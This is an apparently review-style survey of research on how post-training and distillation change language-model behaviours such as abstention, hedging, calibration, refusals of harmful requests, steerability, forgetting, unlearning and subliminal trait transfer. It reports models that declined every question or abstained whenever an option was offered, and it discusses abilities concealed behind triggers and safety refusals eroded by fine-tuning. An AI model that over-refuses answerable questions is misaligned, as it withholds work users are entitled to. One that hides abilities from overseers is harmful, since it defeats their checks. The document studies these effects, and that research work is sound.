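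The right bonus for saying "I don't know" depends on how capable the model is. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than 0.3 only when p is above 65%. Before training, with "I don't know" as an option, Granite 2B got about 45% of the questions right and Qwen 4B about 65%. After training, Granite declined every question and Qwen declined 41%.

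That is roughly what the threshold predicts, though the test had only about 100 questions. But Granite lost more than the threshold requires, because a model that could tell which questions it knew well would have kept answering those.

By contrast, Granite abstained too rarely on open-ended mathematics problems. Only 0.03% of its replies were "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left the rate at zero. As with rare solutions, training can't reinforce an answer that almost never appears in the samples. SFT on data in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know" avoided this problem. Combined with reinforcement learning at a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, it raised abstention to 39%, but correct answers fell to 35%, from 46% before any training.

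Zhang and colleagues' remedy sets a separate bonus for each question. They first estimate p, the probability that an ordinarily trained agent answers the question correctly, and start from a bonus of

1 − p^γ,

where a smaller γ encourages the agent to try. They then lower the bonus if the agent is currently refusing more often than expected, and raise it if it is refusing less. With γ = 0.2, a question that the agent gets right half the time has a starting bonus of 0.13, and one that it gets right 5% of the time has a bonus of 0.45. After SFT, this agent refused 19.2% of questions, was right on 52.9%, and was right on 66.2% of those it attempted. It beat the fixed bonus of 0.2 on both accuracy measures. Pan and colleagues adjust the incentive within each group of samples instead, and their gains are less convincing. Their method beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets, in a single training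 run.

Instructions can produce the same indiscriminate caution without any training. Moon gave factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and stated the scoring rule in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. With the confidence threshold t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell slightly, by less than one percentage point. When forbidden to abstain, the same models got 35% to 61% of the questions right, which means that many of the abstentions withheld correct answers.

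Moon got better results with a method that took the decision to answer away from the model. It asked the model how likely its own answer was to be true, corrected that figure using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the corrected figure was above 50%. The method answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line and the same threshold, the models had answered 7%. But the correction has to be learned from similar questions. With one learned from a different dataset, the method could do worse than always abstaining.

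### Why hedged answers score badly

Human raters and reward models discourage hedging, whereas the program that marks answers in RLVR may ignore the words around an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found in preference data that raters disliked hedging. They didn't favour emphatic certainty either, which was slightly more common in the answers they rejected. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82, with hedged ones lower still. Models trained with RLHF used more words of certainty than of doubt, while their base and instruction-tuned counterparts did the reverse.

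Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers, some beginning "The answer is" and others "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model may prefer the direct version of a correct answer, but it should still rank a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced how often the five models ranked it above a confident wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. One of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time, preferred the hedged correct answer to the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time on multiple-choice arithmetic.

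Hedging usually didn't raise the score even when the answer was wrong, which is when hedging is most appropriate. Fein and colleagues compared hedged and confident versions of the same wrong answer on four test sets. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test set, the hedged version scored higher less than half the time.

Even a weak preference like this can matter, because reward training amplifies it. It also applies to almost every question, unlike a preference for one metaphor or policy, so the model has many opportunities to learn it.

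The bias is fairly easy to remove from the reward model. Fein and colleagues found the direction in its internal states that separates hedged from direct wording, and subtracted it. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer almost disappeared. Accuracy on a general test of reward models barely changed for four of the five reward models, and fell by 2.2 points for the oldest one. Even without the penalty, the assistant still has to learn when doubt is justified.

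### Confidence before and after preference training

A model's probabilities can become overconfident even if its wording doesn't change. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer 80% probability. The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a now-dated plot in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's matched much less well.

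Moon found a loss of this kind between SFT and preference training. Overconfidence rose in all four model families tested, by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Moon measured overconfidence on 500 multiple-choice questions as the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of questions answered correctly. The four families aren't fully independent, because two of them share nearly the same training recipe.

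Most of the damage looks like the sharpening that reward training produces elsewhere. When Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single temperature, the difference in calibration between the two stages almost vanished. Preference training had exaggerated the models' confidence, but they were still about as good as before at giving their right answers higher probabilities than their wrong ones. A developer with access to the probabilities can therefore largely undo the change, but someone who sees only the text of a reply can't.

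Moon's results also show that training can affect hedging and declining differently. The step that made the models more overconfident also improved all four families' scores under the stated rule for abstaining. This fits the Tülu 3 results, where DPO raised abstention in most scenarios. After preference training, a model may be more willing to decline and still be too sure of the answers it gives. A developer who tracks only abstention would see an improvement and miss the overconfidence.

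### Refusing harmful requests

Models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning already-trained assistants on ordinary, widely used instruction data made them somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests. The effect was smaller than with data chosen to cause harm.

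Refusals probably become rarer for a similar reason to abstentions. If every example in the new data shows a request followed by a helpful answer, nothing in the training objective preserves the refusal rate, and the model may generalise from these examples and comply with requests it used to refuse. Distillation can have the same effect if the teacher's outputs include few refusals. A company that adapts an assistant to summarise invoices therefore has reason to retest its refusals afterwards, even though invoices have nothing to do with safety.

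The number of refusals is a poor measure for such a test, because a model can refuse often and still refuse the wrong things. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 frontier models on biology prompts at different levels of risk and scored how well their refusals separated the levels. The score, Youden's J, is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% below that of earlier versions. This drop could come from refusing fewer dangerous requests or more harmless ones, so it doesn't by itself show that the model has become more compliant.

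On prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses, half of the 18 models also expressed reservations and then partly complied. A test that records only whether the model refused can't detect this pattern, and a test that flags cautious language could misclassify these responses as refusals.

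## Is a lost behaviour gone, or only harder to reach?

When a new model no longer declines unanswerable questions, the fix depends on whether it is still able to. If it is, a line in the system prompt or a little extra training may be enough. If training has erased the ability, the developer has to teach it again or return to an earlier version. The model's ordinary answers look the same in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by using progressively stronger methods to bring the behaviour back.

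### Four ways to look for a missing behaviour

The easiest test is an explicit instruction, such as the system prompt that raised abstention in AbstentionBench or the verbalized-sampling request that recovered variety. If the instruction brings the behaviour back, the model still has it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the behaviour is gone, because a different wording might have worked.

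A behaviour that has become rare may still appear if we draw many samples from the model, just as pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. One appearance is enough to show that the model can still produce the behaviour, unless a lucky guess would look the same. If the behaviour never appears, we can conclude that it is rare, but it may not be gone.

A tester can also put examples of the behaviour in the prompt. If the model then shows the behaviour, it may only be copying the examples, so the test needs cases that differ from them. A failure doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone, because post-training can weaken a model's ability to learn from a prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models struggled to adapt to a pattern given in context, while base models did so very well. Models given a modified form of post-training usually matched the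 base models.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) defines an ability as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger recovers it without any change to the weights, and as erased if none does. This distinction is useful for users, who can't change the weights. But according to the paper, light fine-tuning can bring back some "erased" knowledge, so traces of it may remain in the model.

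The most demanding test is to retrain the model briefly and measure how fast the behaviour returns. A capable model learns many things quickly, so its speed has to be compared with that of a similar model that never had the behaviour. *Lost but not erased* (2026) made this comparison with speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another, like a child adopted abroad. Models that had started with German relearned it faster than models with no earlier exposure learned it. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never been trained on German.

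Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked how well tests can tell a hidden fact from one never learned, using two small models trained on the birthplaces of invented people. Kaleem trained some copies to stop giving 48 of the answers but froze their lower layers, so the facts had to remain there. Other copies were never taught those 48 facts. Both kinds rarely named the right city, and rewording the questions didn't separate them. Retraining on half of the 48 people did, though imperfectly. On the other half, a hidden fact improved more than a never-taught one in 65% to 80% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

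Kaleem applied two standard methods for making models forget, and the tests gave conflicting results. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states found no more trace of the facts than in a model that had never been taught them, yet the models relearned the facts much faster than a never-taught model learned them. The models also gave the correct city a far lower probability than a never-taught model did, which is a sign that training had suppressed the answer.

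### Training a model towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) applied the instruction test repeatedly while training pushed a model towards one view. They took their questions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable actions each. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism, or tolerance of uncertainty versus a wish for structure. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

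For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, or pole, making twelve runs per model and setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held out all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, from training. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching action both when told to follow one pole and when told to follow the other.

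Under SFT, the default shifted first, with the models choosing the trained pole on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Llama's steerability fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates, about a tenth of a pass, and to 0.9% after three passes. The results for work and family were almost the same, with a 99% default and 1% steerability. Llama had therefore learned a general lean towards one pole, not just the answers to particular questions.

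A model's default can become fixed while the model remains steerable. With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every penalty strength (β), but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse, so these values are converted.) With RLHF, weakening the penalty from β = 0.2 to β = 0.001 raised the share of trained-pole defaults from 52% to 92%, and steerability also fell faster when the penalty was weaker.

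Disagreement in the preference data gave little protection. At the weakest penalty, the default still reached 93% when a quarter of the labels favoured the opposing pole, and 70% when 45% did. Each training question had only one label, so labels could disagree across questions but never on the same question. With a 75/25 split, the reward model learned the majority's rule and scored the majority's answer higher on almost every question, so most of the minority's share was lost before the assistant's own training began.

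The multiple-choice results exaggerate the loss. Late in SFT, Llama picked the trained action on almost every question, whichever pole the instruction named. When it had to argue for the opposing pole in its own words, its answers averaged 4.89 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the instruction. The original model had scored 6.28. So Llama could still argue for the opposing view, though less firmly, when it rarely chose that view from a list. The penalty also had a different effect in free text, where steerability after RLHF was lower at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.001.

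### Can't or won't?

A model may fail to follow a requested view because it can't tell which answer expresses that view, or because it can tell but won't give that answer. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues showed the model the same question with a description of one of two opposing views and asked which action matched it. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching action. In a smaller group, it recognised the right answer but didn't choose it when instructed, which is consistent with refusal.

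They then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone, covering both poles:

| Llama-3.1 | Chooses trained pole by default | Steerable to both poles | Recognises both poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

These figures are averages over twelve runs, and in one run the default fell to 35%. In most runs, though, the model recovered the ability to take either side and kept its trained default. A developer who wants a consistent default therefore doesn't have to accept losing steerability.

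It is less clear that the ability was in the model all along. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one may help with the other. There was also no comparison with a model that had never been steerable. In a second experiment, Dierking and colleagues used survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. The original Llama was steerable on 46% of them, one-sided training lowered this to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%. Since the final figure is well above the original, recognition training must have taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had lost.

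All of this training was deliberately one-sided and used multiple-choice questions, with a single run for each configuration. Commercial assistants learn from many objectives at once, so the experiments show what sustained training towards one view can do to steerability, but not how much of it any released assistant has lost.

### Choosing how often each view appears

Recognition training leaves the default narrow. For questions where several views deserve a place, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer states how often each view should appear. Let p(s) be the share of the model's answers that express view s, and q(s) the target share. Training then maximises

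J(π) − κ × Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s)),

where J(π) is the ordinary RLHF objective, with its KL penalty of strength β, and κ is the strength of the new penalty. At the optimum, p(s) is proportional to

p_R(s)^(β/(β+κ)) × q(s)^(κ/(β+κ)),

where p_R(s) is the share that ordinary RLHF would give. Suppose RLHF would express one of two views 99.9% of the time, and the target is an even split. With β = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, that view's share falls to about 97%. With κ = 0.9 it falls to about 67%. Among answers that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay as RLHF would set them, so the method doesn't undo what the reward has taught the model about presenting each view well.

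One judge model identifies the prompts that involve the chosen dimension, and another rates the stance of each answer from 1 to 7. Dierking and colleagues tried this twice with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each time rewarding one pole of one dimension and setting a target on another. In the first run, the default on the rewarded dimension rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the default rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

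The implementation matches the target across all relevant prompts combined, so a model could meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. A user who repeated a question would then see no variety. Dierking and colleagues haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability. Someone also has to choose the target, which means deciding which views deserve space and how much.

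### From hidden to erased

Earlier studies support the idea that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities rather than removing them. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's capabilities. It usually added a minimal "wrapper" over them, and a capability could return after a few steps of further training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argued that scores often fall because the link between a task and the knowledge it needs has weakened, not because the knowledge is lost.

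Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case where hidden knowledge partly came back by itself. They trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, then on new people whose details overlapped only with group B's. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly and permanently declined. The model never saw group A during the second round of training, so the facts it recovered must have survived the collapse.

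Palit and colleagues trace the two kinds of forgetting to different changes in the network. Early training moved the internal representations of all the facts in the same direction, towards answers common in the new data. The old facts kept their positions relative to one another, but the output layer now scored the wrong answers higher. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once the model had learned the new facts, the shift interfered with those too, and further training reversed it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact kept accumulating and caused the lasting loss. When the new people's details overlapped with both groups, recall declined steadily and did not recover.

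Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting*, measured how far apart the two stages can be. They trained a model on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The model soon stopped using the omitted rules in its own text, but it could still interpret them in a prompt and continue the text correctly. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more updates.

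The learning rate, η, sets the size of each update and affects the two stages differently. After t steps, updates that all push a weight in the same direction move it by about η × t, while random updates partly cancel and move it by about η × √t. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady push and 1/η² for random drift. Luo and colleagues found the first pattern in the suppression of output and the second in the decay of internal representations, so halving the learning rate would double the time to suppression but quadruple the time to erasure.

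A small English and French model went through the same stages when fine-tuned on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before 100 updates. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data within about the first 100 updates, but recovery was much slower after that.

These experiments also show how the recovery tests can mislead. While the grammar model could still interpret deleted rules, it didn't produce them even when they were included in the prompt, so a failed prompt doesn't show that a behaviour is gone. Slow relearning doesn't show this either, because the model relearned the simplest rules more slowly than a new network learned them, as it first had to undo the suppression. It relearned more complex rules much faster than a new network did, until the internal representations had decayed.

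The deleted rules had made up half of the original output, so they weren't rare behaviours. A behaviour that the original model showed in 1% of answers may have weaker internal support and decay sooner, but none of these studies tested that.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, chemistry or how to use software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and used no KL penalty. Among models with similar scores on the new task, those trained with GRPO kept nearly all their performance on older benchmarks, while those trained with SFT lost much more.

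Forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting best. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition task and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved were much weaker predictors. GRPO keeps the model close to the original because it trains on answers the model already gives, whereas SFT can train it to produce text it would never have written. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in the toy task by using SFT with the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

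Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, in both Llama and Qwen models, and attributed this to training on the model's own outputs. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied the same idea to supervised fine-tuning by mixing the model's own answers to earlier tasks into the training data. In its hardest test, the average change in performance on those tasks improved from −13.93 to −0.65 with a 10% replay budget.

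However, much of the gap in forgetting between SFT and RL may come from how researchers tune SFT. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of examples per update. On a tool-use task, one gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new skill but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. Where *Retaining by Doing* had reported the most forgetting from SFT, another setting matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. These results weaken the claim that SFT causes forgetting because it trains the model on text it didn't write. They don't overturn *RL's Razor*, which also searched many settings, but on a smaller model.

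Gentle settings did not prevent all losses. On bar-exam questions, the best compromise for SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older abilities. A method that trains on the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Most of the losses in the study were on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores held up better. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may remain but be harder to elicit. Dierking and colleagues instead saw larger losses in multiple choice, so testing a behaviour in only one format can make it look more or less damaged than it is.

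Low forgetting on benchmarks is also weak evidence that a model has kept its rare behaviours. Cutting a behaviour from 2% of answers to 0.02% adds only about 0.07 to the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues measured, compared with about 0.51 for turning an even split between two answers into 90% and 10%. A model can therefore stay close to the original by this measure and still lose nearly all of a rare behaviour. Reinforcement learning may protect coding and general knowledge better than SFT, but in Song and colleagues' experiments it still removed most of the models' "I don't know" answers.

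## What does a distilled model fail to inherit from its teacher?

A model that has stopped showing a behaviour may still hold traces of it in its weights, and retraining can sometimes bring it back. A distilled student, however, has its own weights and learns from the teacher only through the teacher's output on prompts the developer chose. If the teacher rarely or never shows a behaviour on those prompts, the student has little to learn it from. Most students start as already trained models, and distillation can also weaken behaviours they had before.

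### Copying the top answer or the whole distribution

The richest form of distillation uses the teacher's probability for every possible next token. If p(a) is the teacher's probability of token a and s(a) is the student's, training minimises

−Σ p(a) log s(a),

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. A cheaper form uses only the teacher's most likely token at each step. The sum then shrinks to −log s(top), which is lowest when the student gives that token a probability of 1. Many developers instead have the teacher write sample answers and train the student on the text, as in the SFT stage of Olmo 3.

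Suppose a teacher responds to a certain kind of question with "I'm not sure" 3% of the time and with an answer the other 97%, and that the first token settles which it will be. A perfectly trained student would end up with these rates:

| What the student trains on | Rate of "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | 3% |
| One sampled reply to each of 1,000 such questions | about 3%, learned from about 30 examples |
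| The same replies, keeping only correct answers | 0% |
| The teacher's most likely token at each step | 0% |

Real students don't match their teachers exactly, and some forms of distillation penalise them less than others for losing a rare behaviour. If the student's rate drops from 3% to 0.1%, the loss above rises by about 0.073. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, often with the reverse KL divergence, which rises by only about 0.026 for the same drop. If the behaviour disappeared completely, the first loss would be infinite, while the second would rise by about 0.03.

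*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared students with 198 million parameters, trained on ordinary web text to match either the teacher's full distribution or only its top token. The teachers were well calibrated, with confidence and accuracy differing by about half a percentage point on average. Students trained on the full distribution were also well calibrated, but those trained on the top token were overconfident, and longer training made them more so, as the formula predicts.

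Students trained on the teacher's full distribution weren't perfect copies either. They matched the larger teachers poorly where they were less confident, and Busbridge and colleagues suggest that small students have trouble learning rare outcomes. Their calibration test is only indirect evidence for this, because it measures only the probability of the most likely token.

### What a headline score leaves out

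Even a student that matches every probability does so only on the training prompts. If a teacher declines unanswerable questions and the developer's prompts are all answerable, the student never sees the teacher decline. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, builds a general argument on this point. Researchers typically report that a student's main score is close to its teacher's, and readers take this as a sign that the teacher's other abilities have survived. That doesn't follow, because training compares the two models only on certain outputs and certain prompts. Wang calls distillation a "lossy projection" and defines the loss of an ability c as the average of

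d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x))

over prompts x on which the ability matters. Here φ is some observable sign of the ability in the teacher T or the student S, and d measures how far apart they are. For abstention, the prompts would have to include unanswerable questions.

Wang lists nine kinds of loss that a headline score can miss:

| Kind of loss | What the score may show | What the student may lose |
|---|---|---|
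| Predictive distribution | The same top answer | The teacher's probabilities for other answers |
| Internal representations | Similar output | The structure that produced it |
| Limits of ability | Good average accuracy | Reliability on unusual inputs or for some groups |
| Privacy | Usefulness on the task | Protection against revealing training examples |
| Calibration and abstention | Correct answers when forced to answer | Knowing when not to answer |
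| Process | Correct final answers | Checking its work and recovering from its own errors |
| Grounding | Factual-looking text | Choosing and citing the right evidence |
| Safety boundary | A typical refusal style | Refusing the right requests and resisting manipulation |
| Rare cases and diversity | Common patterns | Unusual answers and minority classes |

The table draws on separate studies of particular losses, so it shows that they can happen but not how often. One study of distilled code models found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher that did not show up in accuracy scores. Wang proposes a "Distillation Loss Statement", in which developers say which abilities they tested, which ones declined, and why they accept the decline. Wang doesn't ask for lossless distillation, since some of a teacher's behaviours are unwanted.

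### Telling lost refusals from random variation

Comparing a student with its teacher can't show whether distillation caused a loss, because fine-tuning on other answers might have done the same damage. It also can't show how much of the difference is due to chance. Rath (2026) dealt with both problems in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, a study of students with 135 million to 3.8 billion parameters.

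The study used BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias with an "unknown" option on every question. A question might mention a young person and an old one and ask which is bad with computers. In 12,148 questions, half of the test, the text gives no basis for choosing, so "unknown" is correct. In the other half, the text contains enough information to answer. Rath calls choosing "unknown" a refusal, although it is abstention.

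Rath compared three versions of each student. The reference model was the student before any new training. The distilled version learned from a larger teacher's replies to 51,760 prompts. The control learned from the replies that came with those prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset. Rath describes Alpaca's replies as human-written, but an OpenAI model generated the original set. Comparing the distilled version with the control therefore tests the effect of changing the source of the replies, not the effect of using machine text instead of human text.

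The main measure is refusal loss. Of the questions that the reference model answered with "unknown", it is the share where the trained model picked the person who fits the stereotype. Some refusal loss would occur without any training because models sample their answers randomly. Rath therefore reran the reference model with different random seeds and measured the same change between runs, called the churn floor. It ranged from under 1% to 27%, so a raw refusal loss of 20% could be a serious decline in one model and ordinary variation in another.

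The table shows how far the loss exceeds the floor, in percentage points. Ranges cover three training runs, but Phi had only one run of each kind.

| Student | Reference chose "unknown" | Churn floor | Excess loss, control | Excess loss, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 83% | 0.4% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
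| OLMo-2-1B | 19% | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 15.7 |

Gemma and Phi abstained often and consistently, and distillation did more damage than the control in both. The gap was about 2 points for Phi and 1.6 to 2.8 points for Gemma, where it appeared in all three pairs of runs. When all switches from "unknown" to a named person are counted, stereotyped or not, Gemma lost 10% to 15% of its earlier abstentions through distillation and 6% to 10% in the control.

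SmolLM2 rarely chose "unknown", and usually in only one of its five attempts at a question. Its distilled version kept a share of these choices about 4 points lower than the control's, but no lower than that of a rerun of the reference model. OLMo-2-1B was so inconsistent that whether the control or the distilled version kept more abstentions changed from run to run. Distillation therefore caused a loss beyond those in both the rerun and the control only where the original abstentions were reliable, and even there most of the loss in Gemma also occurred in the control.

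A model that gives more stereotyped answers overall will also give more of them to questions it used to decline. To adjust for this, Rath divided each model's refusal loss by its overall rate of stereotyped answers. After this adjustment, both trained versions of Gemma still gave stereotyped answers to previously declined questions about 15 to 25 times as readily as a rerun did.

### Bias scores that improve when a model gets worse

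Average bias scores missed these losses or showed them as gains. Rath tested the scores by altering the reference SmolLM2's recorded answers. When Rath changed 5% of its refusals to stereotyped answers, an overall stereotype score detected the change in 44% of trials, while refusal loss with the floor subtracted detected it in 98%. When Rath moved refusals to different questions without changing the totals, the average scores detected the change in only 10% to 13% of trials, while refusal loss detected it in 95%.

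The third alteration replaced answers with "unknown" on questions that the text settles. This makes a model less useful, but a common score for following the text over the stereotype showed an improvement in 99% of trials. The score counts only stereotyped answers as failures, so abstaining counts as success. Counting only the questions on which the model named someone cut these false improvements to 12%.

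The same thing happened in an early run with a real student model, SmolLM2 distilled from Gemma-2-9B. It appeared to improve by 20 points at following the text, but it named a person on only 60% of the relevant questions, compared with 99% for the reference model, and its accuracy had fallen by a third. On the questions where it did name someone, the improvement was under 5 points.

### A repair that taught the wrong habit

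Most of the new stereotyped answers came on questions where the teacher abstained. The students gave these answers because their training text contained almost no examples of abstaining, not because they had copied the teacher's bias. The natural fix was to add such examples, and Rath tried this on SmolLM2, with examples making up 1% to 7% of the training data.

The repaired students chose "unknown" on nearly every BBQ question, including those that the text settled. Rath then gave them 2,376 school science questions, all answerable, with and without an extra option reading "Cannot be determined":

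| Version of SmolLM2 | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with it | Chose "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| Control | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% abstention examples | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 7% abstention examples | 75% | 4% | 95% |

The students' scientific knowledge was intact, but they had learned to choose an abstention option whenever one was available. Rath calls this option capture. Training them on each ambiguous question alongside a version that the text settles, with the correct answer to both, didn't teach them to tell the two apart. Preference training with DPO also produced option capture. All the collapsed students improved on the bias scores that don't measure whether a model commits to an answer.

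Much smaller doses of paired examples (0.1% to 0.5%) kept most of the original abstentions. They also lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 4 points on questions that the text answers, and some option capture remained on other tests. Adding a KL penalty towards the reference model best preserved the pattern of abstentions, but left them as rare as before. Song and colleagues had more success with unanswerable problems in reinforcement learning, but their models had to write "I don't know" rather than select it from listed options.

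Rath also asked the BBQ questions without answer options. The questions on which a student no longer abstained in the multiple-choice format were no more likely than others to get a stereotyped reply, and they accounted for only 2% to 3% of such replies. The measured loss therefore matters most where software makes a model choose from a fixed list, such as when it fills in fields of a medical record. It is little evidence of bias in ordinary conversation. Nobody has repeated the study on students above 3.8 billion parameters.

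### Suppressed abilities and fresh students

In Rath's study, the students started from trained models and lost some of their own habits. A student with random starting weights has no habits or abilities of its own. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this to remove abilities on purpose in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge but often only hides it, so Lee and colleagues asked whether the hidden knowledge survives distillation.

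Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on arithmetic. They used three standard unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the first model and multiplication and division in the second. They then distilled each suppressed model into a new model of the same design, which started from random weights and was trained to match the teacher's full output probabilities.

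When trained again on the missing ability, the suppressed teachers regained it quickly, but the students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. The result was weaker in arithmetic with one of the unlearning methods. That method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the suppressed problems, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and the student could learn what the teacher still showed of the ability.

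A further experiment isolates the role of the starting weights. Lee and colleagues took a model that knew Korean and trained it to match the outputs of one that had never seen Korean, until the two were almost indistinguishable. It still relearned Korean fast. A randomly initialised student trained to match the same outputs did not. They also tried students in between, by mixing a suppressed model's weights with random noise:

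new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise,

where β sets the size of the noise. The larger α was, the less of the old weights survived and the slower the ability came back.

Distillation therefore removes behaviours more permanently than the training described so far. When reward training suppresses a behaviour, the information behind it may stay in the weights for a long time, as Luo and colleagues found with their artificial grammar. If the developer then distils that model into a new student, the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs and doesn't inherit that information. The developer can still go back to the teacher, but someone who has only the student can't recover the behaviour with a prompt or a few training steps.

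That last step is an inference for dispositions such as candour, because Lee and colleagues suppressed whole abilities that a large part of the training data had covered. It also depends on the student starting from random weights, since a pretrained student may already have learned to express doubt from its own training text, whatever the teacher does.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

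Other experiments seem to show the opposite, with students picking up traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues found that when a teacher prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too (summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*). They called this subliminal learning.

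They also proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A sketch shows why. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be the matrix that turns a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The outputs then differ by Jδ. In the simplest case, a step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJδ, and the overlap between that change and δ is

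δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²,

which is never negative. The content of the data doesn't enter into it. But the theorem doesn't say how far the student will move, or whether anyone will notice.

The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. With a medium-sized add-on, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies about favourite animals, up from 9%. This fell to 13% when they tested the same student without the system prompt used in its training. Very small and very large add-ons weakened the effect, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

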